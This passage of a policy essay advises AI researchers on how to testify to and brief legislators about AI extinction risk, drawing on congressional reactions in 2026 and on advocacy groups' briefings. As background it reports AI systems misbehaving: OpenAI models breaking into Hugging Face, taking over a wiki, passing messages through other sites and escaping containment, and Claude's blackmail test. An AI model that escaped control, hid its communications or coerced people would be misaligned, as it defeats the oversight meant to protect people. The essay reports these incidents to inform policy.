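David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, called this plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve a company's interests. He had made the same charge against Amodei in August (Fortune, 2026), so the September warnings and the plan's details seem to have made little difference to him. Trump raised nearly the opposite objection in his September 14 post, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy (quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol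 Hill*, Solender, 2026). Strict rules could ruin some companies and protect others, but the two men can't both be right about how the rules would affect Anthropic.

In exit polls, a majority of voters rated AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" when choosing a candidate for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. Yet Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. Both can be true, since people may call an issue important when a pollster names it even if candidates seldom lead with it. The poll answer also combined AI with data centers, so it doesn't distinguish voters worried about their electricity bills from voters worried about extinction. The result is therefore weak evidence that Coxon's warning changed any votes.

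The new majority will still need Republican support. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would need four Republicans to end debate on most bills and 11 to override a veto if every senator voted. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto threat favors "light-touch" rules. The institute would prefer such rules anyway, but these numbers support the prediction that a strict bill will struggle while Trump is president.

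In early December, with the lame-duck session still under way, Democrats were describing their AI plans as work for the new Congress (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026)). They had little reason to accept a Republican compromise when they could write their own bill in January.

### Why the effect of the words is hard to isolate

OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face and then taken over a German wiki for two months. In the same week as Coxon's post, six research groups said the models had used at least ten other sites to pass messages. Legislators were responding to these events before they had heard of Coxon. On August 24, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking a September mark-up of the Frontier Act and new language on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face incident (Kelley 2026,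 *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Members of Congress often cited the incidents when they explained their actions. When Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger to computer networks. Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI over the hacking. Legislators may prefer to cite incidents because they are easier to defend than predictions, so the extinction warnings may still have influenced them.

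The timing suggests that the warnings had some effect. The Hugging Face incident had been public for weeks without causing a comparable response, but from September 9 to 11 dozens of members spoke up. Coxon's post and his colleagues' replies are the most obvious explanation for the sudden change, though the new reports about other sites came out at almost the same time. A reasonable reading is that the warnings made members speak when they did, and the incidents gave them something specific to legislate about.

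The election makes the response harder to interpret. Democrats could use the warnings to criticise Republican leaders for doing nothing, and a member can demand urgent action with little political risk when the House is about to leave for six weeks. The election also gave both parties a reason to delay. In a year without an election, the same post might have led to fewer statements and either more or less negotiation.

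Coxon and his colleagues also differed from most experts who testify, who lose nothing by giving a warning. Coxon gave up equity in a company that was about to list its shares, and Hubinger spoke against his employer's interest in reassuring the public. Listeners may have inferred from this that the speakers believed what they said, and would not have had the same reason to infer it about a professor who used the same words in a hearing.

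Earlier warnings are the best evidence that the claim alone was not enough to make Congress respond. Hinton's estimate and Helen Toner's Senate testimony both came well before September, and Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". None of those statements led dozens of members to demand action within three days. Since the claim was largely the same, the difference must have come mostly from who made it, what AI systems had recently done, and how ready the public and Congress were to listen.

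## Accounts from lawmakers and briefers, and how researchers can testify

Campaigners have published accounts of hundreds of meetings in which they warned lawmakers or their staff about the dangers of AI, including extinction. They all want stricter rules, and some were raising money or promoting a book when they wrote. None could compare the behavior of these lawmakers with that of similar lawmakers who had no meeting. Their accounts are still the most detailed public record of how lawmakers react to these warnings in private.

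### Briefings in Westminster and Ottawa

Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez briefed over 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that at least 80% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

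She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk". The listener will ask how, and a policy adviser without scientific standing then has to prove an unfamiliar claim from scratch. She prefers to quote the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety and show the list of signatories, which includes Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some lawmakers are surprised that the people building the technology signed it, and she can then explain what worries the signatories. If a lawmaker suspects the executives of hyping their products, she points to Hinton, who left Google to speak out, and to employees who were willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars.

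One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met agreed to support its campaign publicly, although people had told the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. This is good evidence that lawmakers do not always disengage when they hear the word "extinction". But the text is easier to sign than it sounds, because it attributes the call for action on extinction risk to Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives. The lawmakers themselves assert that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI.

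By May 2026 ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to a 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author. About half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. The two writers disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They conclude that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as fast as the quickest of eight other British campaigns, but concede that gaining signatures is not the same as changing policy. The climate campaign in their comparison, the Big Ask, led to the Climate Change Act of 2008.

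Some supporters who signed also acted in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It also defines superintelligence, partly by its ability to "escape human oversight", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. In a later PoliticsHome article, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take up the idea.

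On September 8 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Coxon also published his warning on September 8, but MPs must give notice of such bills in advance, so the warning did not prompt the bill.

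The British case shows an unusually clear path from private briefings to proposed legal text, because ControlAI helped write the amendment. But persuading ordinary members has limited effect there, because the government controls most legislation. By lgonza's count, the AI industry had at least 530 meetings with British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and ControlAI had about one.

ControlAI's method seems to work outside Britain too. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) reports that the group's lead in Canada, a former safety scientist in Bengio's research group, has briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, and that more than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the campaign's statement there. The account is partly a recruitment pitch, as its title suggests.

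### Meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023, around the time of Altman's first Senate hearing, Akash Wasil of the Center for AI Safety held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published conversation with hath. He had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but many found it plausible and some were already worried. Few planned to do anything about it, and staffers often said they were glad someone else was thinking about the problem.

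About 10% of the offices were considering AI legislation of their own. Wasil counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill, and he thinks most of the trip's value came from finding such people. Averaging the reactions from all his meetings would have hidden this. Because staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, he gives less weight to their praise than to their actions, such as sending him a draft or introducing him to a colleague.

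The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, tried to turn this kind of access into laws. Green-Lowe, its executive director, reported in a 2025 funding appeal that the group had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. The group published a model bill with mandatory audits and a government office that could block unsafe systems. Green-Lowe also said that three congressional offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, including changes to strengthen a safety office and protect safety officials' financial independence. None of the bills passed. Green-Lowe followed Washington norms in not naming the offices, so outsiders cannot check the claim about the edits.

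The Center for AI Policy soon closed for lack of money, as it announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*. The closure resulted from donors' decisions, so it is weak evidence of how Congress had received the group's message. It shows that building relationships with congressional offices takes years of funding, and a single visit from a researcher cannot replace those relationships.

### Candour or moderation

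These advocates disagree about how frightening a message should be. Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he calls much of what AI safety advocates tell policymakers cowardly. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where the other guests' boldest warning was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe people out, and that this could start within three years.

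In September 2026, the top Democrat on a House committee took the opposite view, telling Solender that visitors who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually lose credibility. Both politicians are anonymous, and their views may not be typical. Soares chose an anecdote that supported him, and the Democrat was answering a reporter in the week of Coxon's post.

Soares also cites early praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Five of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached praised it strongly. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who liked it in private would endorse it publicly. The same essay asks readers to order the book. His evidence shows that some influential people welcome blunt warnings, but it doesn't show that bluntness changes how legislators vote.

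Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 draw opposite lessons from its failure. The friend thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because nobody who feared extinction would ask only for annual safety reports. He admits the case fits both views. But the bill required far more than reports, and a legislative staff analysis opened with a warning about extinction, both of which count against his explanation. The weaker SB 53 has since become law, which supports the friend's view of what can pass but doesn't show that the law will prevent a catastrophe.

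The best argument for candour is that legislators have to divide their time and money among many dangers, and cannot do so well if experts conceal the one they fear most. If a researcher fears losing control of AI but talks only about bioterrorism, the result may be a law on DNA orders and a committee that believes it has dealt with the problem. Wasil had included loss of control in a longer list of threats but rarely emphasised it. He came to regret this, and said he would emphasise it more if he started again.

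Lawmakers can also find out that a witness has understated their concerns. Altman left extinction out of his opening statement in May 2023, but Senator Blumenthal read out an older remark Altman had made about it. The exchange did Altman little lasting harm, but a less prominent witness might not be invited back. Most AI researchers have posts, papers and interviews that a staffer can find in minutes. If these are much more alarming than the testimony, members may wonder what else the witness has left out.

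Researchers also have good reason to testify in moderate terms. Members cannot check a theory about superintelligence, so they judge a witness partly on claims they can check and on whether other experts agree. If they dismiss a researcher as an extremist, the researcher also loses influence over incident reporting and audits, which would help even if the risk of extinction were small. A dramatic forecast can also prove wrong, as in 1976, and damage the credibility of the next expert who gives a warning.

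Blunt claims may also place the speaker in a political camp. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Merve Hickok, who runs a group that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, says money flowing to opposing sides has polarised the field. Super PACs backed by AI companies and their allies call safety advocates "doomers". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the same article, worries instead that many advocates are too close to the companies to propose rules that would hurt them.

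The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Soares asks people to be frank about what they believe, but says they can do so politely, for example by opening with "you don't have to agree with me, Mr. Senator". In the replies to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter who rejects his near-certainty about extinction agrees that people should state what they believe without embarrassment. Another warns against treating a claim as obvious when the listener has never considered it, because the listener may feel foolish for asking questions.

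Researchers can decide which danger to discuss first and how long to spend on it, but they should not leave a committee with a false idea of what they believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% should say so at least once in the written statement, and again if a member asks. Someone who puts it at 1% is being candid rather than timid by saying so. Most scientists can probably tolerate the resistance they meet, since in experiments on climate and health it depended mainly on which policy they supported. But extinction claims were not tested in those experiments, and a researcher who supports a ban on superintelligence should expect more resistance.

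### Hearing or private briefing

Researchers who can both testify and brief lawmakers privately should start with private briefings. The experimental evidence for this comes from other subjects. Zelizer found that short meetings raised cosponsorship of veterans' bills, and no comparable trial exists for hearings. Practitioners' experience also supports starting with briefings. García Martínez found that parliamentarians liked being able to ask "silly questions", and that their staff asked more questions and openly said what they did not understand. She recommends trying new arguments on staff first.

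Private sessions also allow for demonstrations that might help people planning attacks if they were held in public. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), researchers from the Department of Homeland Security let House members try AI models without their usual safeguards in April 2026 to show how the models could help plan attacks.

A hearing creates a record that other experts can check and that legislators can cite, as California did in the findings of SB 53. The evidence for this advantage comes from case history. A researcher who is invited to testify should usually accept, and should say at the hearing what they told members in private, because senators who heard a 20% estimate earlier will notice if the testimony omits it.

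### What to put first

A researcher should probably open with a finding from their own work or a recent event, then explain how it relates to extinction. ControlAI opens with famous signatories because its advisers lack scientific authority, but a scientist who has tested dangerous behavior in AI models has that authority. Company heads may also be the wrong people to cite, because conservatives in the 2026 focus groups were unmoved by executives' warnings but found a real incident persuasive.

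That advice rests on one set of focus groups and on experience. The experimental evidence is only indirect, because the surveys that ranked extinction last among reasons to act polled the public, not legislators. The committee's jurisdiction also matters. A banking committee will want to hear about fraud or financial stability within the first minute, and the witness can still explain the larger danger.

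Plain language matters regardless of what a witness covers first, though this advice rests only on experience. García Martínez avoids terms such as "frontier systems" and gives lawmakers phrases they can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built". She means that programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas AI systems learn their abilities from data in ways their developers only partly understand.

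She also found that objections often rest on unstated assumptions. For example, one parliamentarian thought a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. She suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, because more evidence about AI would not address the objection.

### How to state a probability

A witness who gives a probability should specify the event, the period and the conditions. "There is a 10% chance of disaster" could refer to a market crash or the end of humanity. "I put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 at about 10%, if companies keep building more capable systems without better controls" is harder to misquote. The witness should then explain where the number came from and what would change it.

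This is based on case history, in particular the misquoting of Hansen's 99% figure and the odds that flu experts kept to themselves in 1976. No experiment seems to have tested how legislators respond to different ways of stating the chance of extinction.

Citing someone else's probability estimate is risky. *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for congressional offices, opens by reporting that Anthropic's chief executive sees a 10% to 25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe". The opening gives no time frame or reasons for the estimate, so a staffer learns from it only that an important person believes the figure. Witnesses who give their own estimate should say if it is a personal judgment.

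Soares also warns researchers who think the danger is large against arguing that even a tiny chance deserves attention. One commenter on his essay adds that people often hear this argument and have learned to ignore it. The commenter's claim rests on experience, and the swine flu programme partly contradicts it, though officials then could point to a past pandemic and offer a vaccine.

### Whether to cite an incident

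A researcher should cite a relevant real incident if there is one, since members of Congress have themselves brought up Claude's blackmail test and the Hugging Face break-in. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also linked Congress's interest in AI in autumn 2026 to autonomous cyberattacks.

A witness has to describe an incident exactly, including whether the behavior happened in ordinary use or in a test designed to provoke it. According to the article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a video about the blackmail experiment flopped until its maker changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then drew ten million views. If a witness presented the experiment that way in a hearing, a member who had read the paper could use it to discredit them. The witness should also say what the incident does not prove, since no AI system has yet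 come close to killing everyone.

### What provision to ask for

Staff often asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, and he wished he had brought some. A researcher can bring a paragraph rather than a whole bill. If it says who must do what, by when, and which agency would enforce it, staff have something to edit. This advice comes from experience, and state laws support it. In California, vague concerns disappeared from the bills, while duties to publish and report survived.

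Amending an existing bill may be the easiest route. In January 2026 the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) submitted evidence on the same cybersecurity bill that Sobel later tried to amend, warning about "autonomous and adaptive systems". On February 5 a Conservative MP, Ben Spencer, proposed that companies' incident reports cover "failure modes not previously observed" in their sector that involve such systems, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026) records. The similar wording does not show that the group influenced him, because the British government had used the same two adjectives to define AI since 2023. The amendment is still a good model because it adds to an existing list and a member can support it without believing in superintelligence.

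A witness's request should match the danger they describe, or they should explain why it falls short. A witness who predicts extinction but asks only for an annual report will seem insincere or confused, a point Soares makes about SB 1047. The witness can say that the provision is a first step, then explain what it would reveal and what stronger measure they would support. This advice rests on one disputed case, so it deserves less confidence than the advice to bring a draft.

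Green-Lowe reports that staff constantly asked what other groups thought of his proposals, because offices prefer bills that can pass. A researcher should therefore know who opposes a provision, why they oppose it, and how much it would cost. The Center for AI Policy finished a cost estimate for its own model bill only in its last normal week of work.

### How to disclose interests

House rules already require outside witnesses to disclose related federal grants and payments from foreign governments. AI researchers should also name any AI company they have worked for or own shares in, and their major funders, including safety charities and those charities' donors. Some of the best-known donors to AI safety were also early investors in Anthropic. Opponents of regulation often bring this up, so it is better for members to hear it from the witness.

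Witnesses should disclose conflicts of interest, even if it reduces trust in the short run, because legislators need the information to judge the testimony. This advice rests on case history and experience, and the experiments on scientists' credibility did not test disclosure. When a member asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about conflicts of interest in 2025, he barely answered, and the question remained in the record. Disclosure does not remove bias. After declaring their conflict of interest, lgonza and the co-author still concluded that ControlAI was among the most cost-effective causes to fund.

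### What to send staff afterwards

The best follow-up is one page with the claim, the main evidence, the proposed text and a contact. Wasil's group wrote more than 20 pages for a federal consultation, and he later wished the document had been much shorter. Halfway through his trip, he began carrying a printed one-page summary. In a 2012 survey, state legislators also said they valued brief, understandable material.

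If the researcher made a mistake in the meeting, the first line of the follow-up page should correct it. The rest of the page should answer the questions that the office asked. Crowley and colleagues' trial offers some support for this. Offices that received help tailored to their needs introduced more bills that mentioned research, although the trial could not separate the effect of follow-up from that of the rest of the programme.

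García Martínez recommends following up persistently and says nobody has been angry with her for it. Annoyed offices may not have replied, so her experience is weak evidence about how many reminders are too many. She also brings recent news articles about AI to meetings, and parliamentarians often ask to keep them.

### A worked example

A researcher's draft statement that reads "AI could kill everyone within 15 years, and Congress must act" would give members no way to judge the claim and nothing to vote on. The table shows a revised version for a hypothetical witness who puts the risk at 10%.

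| Part | What the witness might say |
|---|---|
| Claim | "I think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. My main worry is that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them." |
| Evidence | "This summer we learned that an OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and broken into another company's systems. It could not have threatened humanity. But its developer's controls failed, and companies are trying to build much more capable models." |
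| Uncertainty | "My 10% is a judgment, not a measurement, and it assumes that companies continue as they are. Some experts put the risk below 1% and others above 50%. I would lower my estimate if independent tests showed that developers could reliably stop this kind of behavior." |
| Requested provision | "Please require developers of the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours when a model evades their controls, including during internal use. That would not prevent extinction by itself, but it would show you whether the problem is growing. I would also support a power to block models that fail independent safety tests. Your staff have draft text for both." |

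The statement takes about two minutes to read aloud, which leaves time for a sentence about who funds the witness. Much of the wording for the reporting duty could come from SB 53, which already covers models that evade their developers' control. A member who thinks the 10% figure is absurd could still vote for that duty, because the break-in alone justifies it.

The witness gives the number in the first sentence because a reporter may quote only that sentence. Without the number, "AI could kill everyone" would make a more dramatic headline, but the witness would then spend the next round of questions explaining what they meant.
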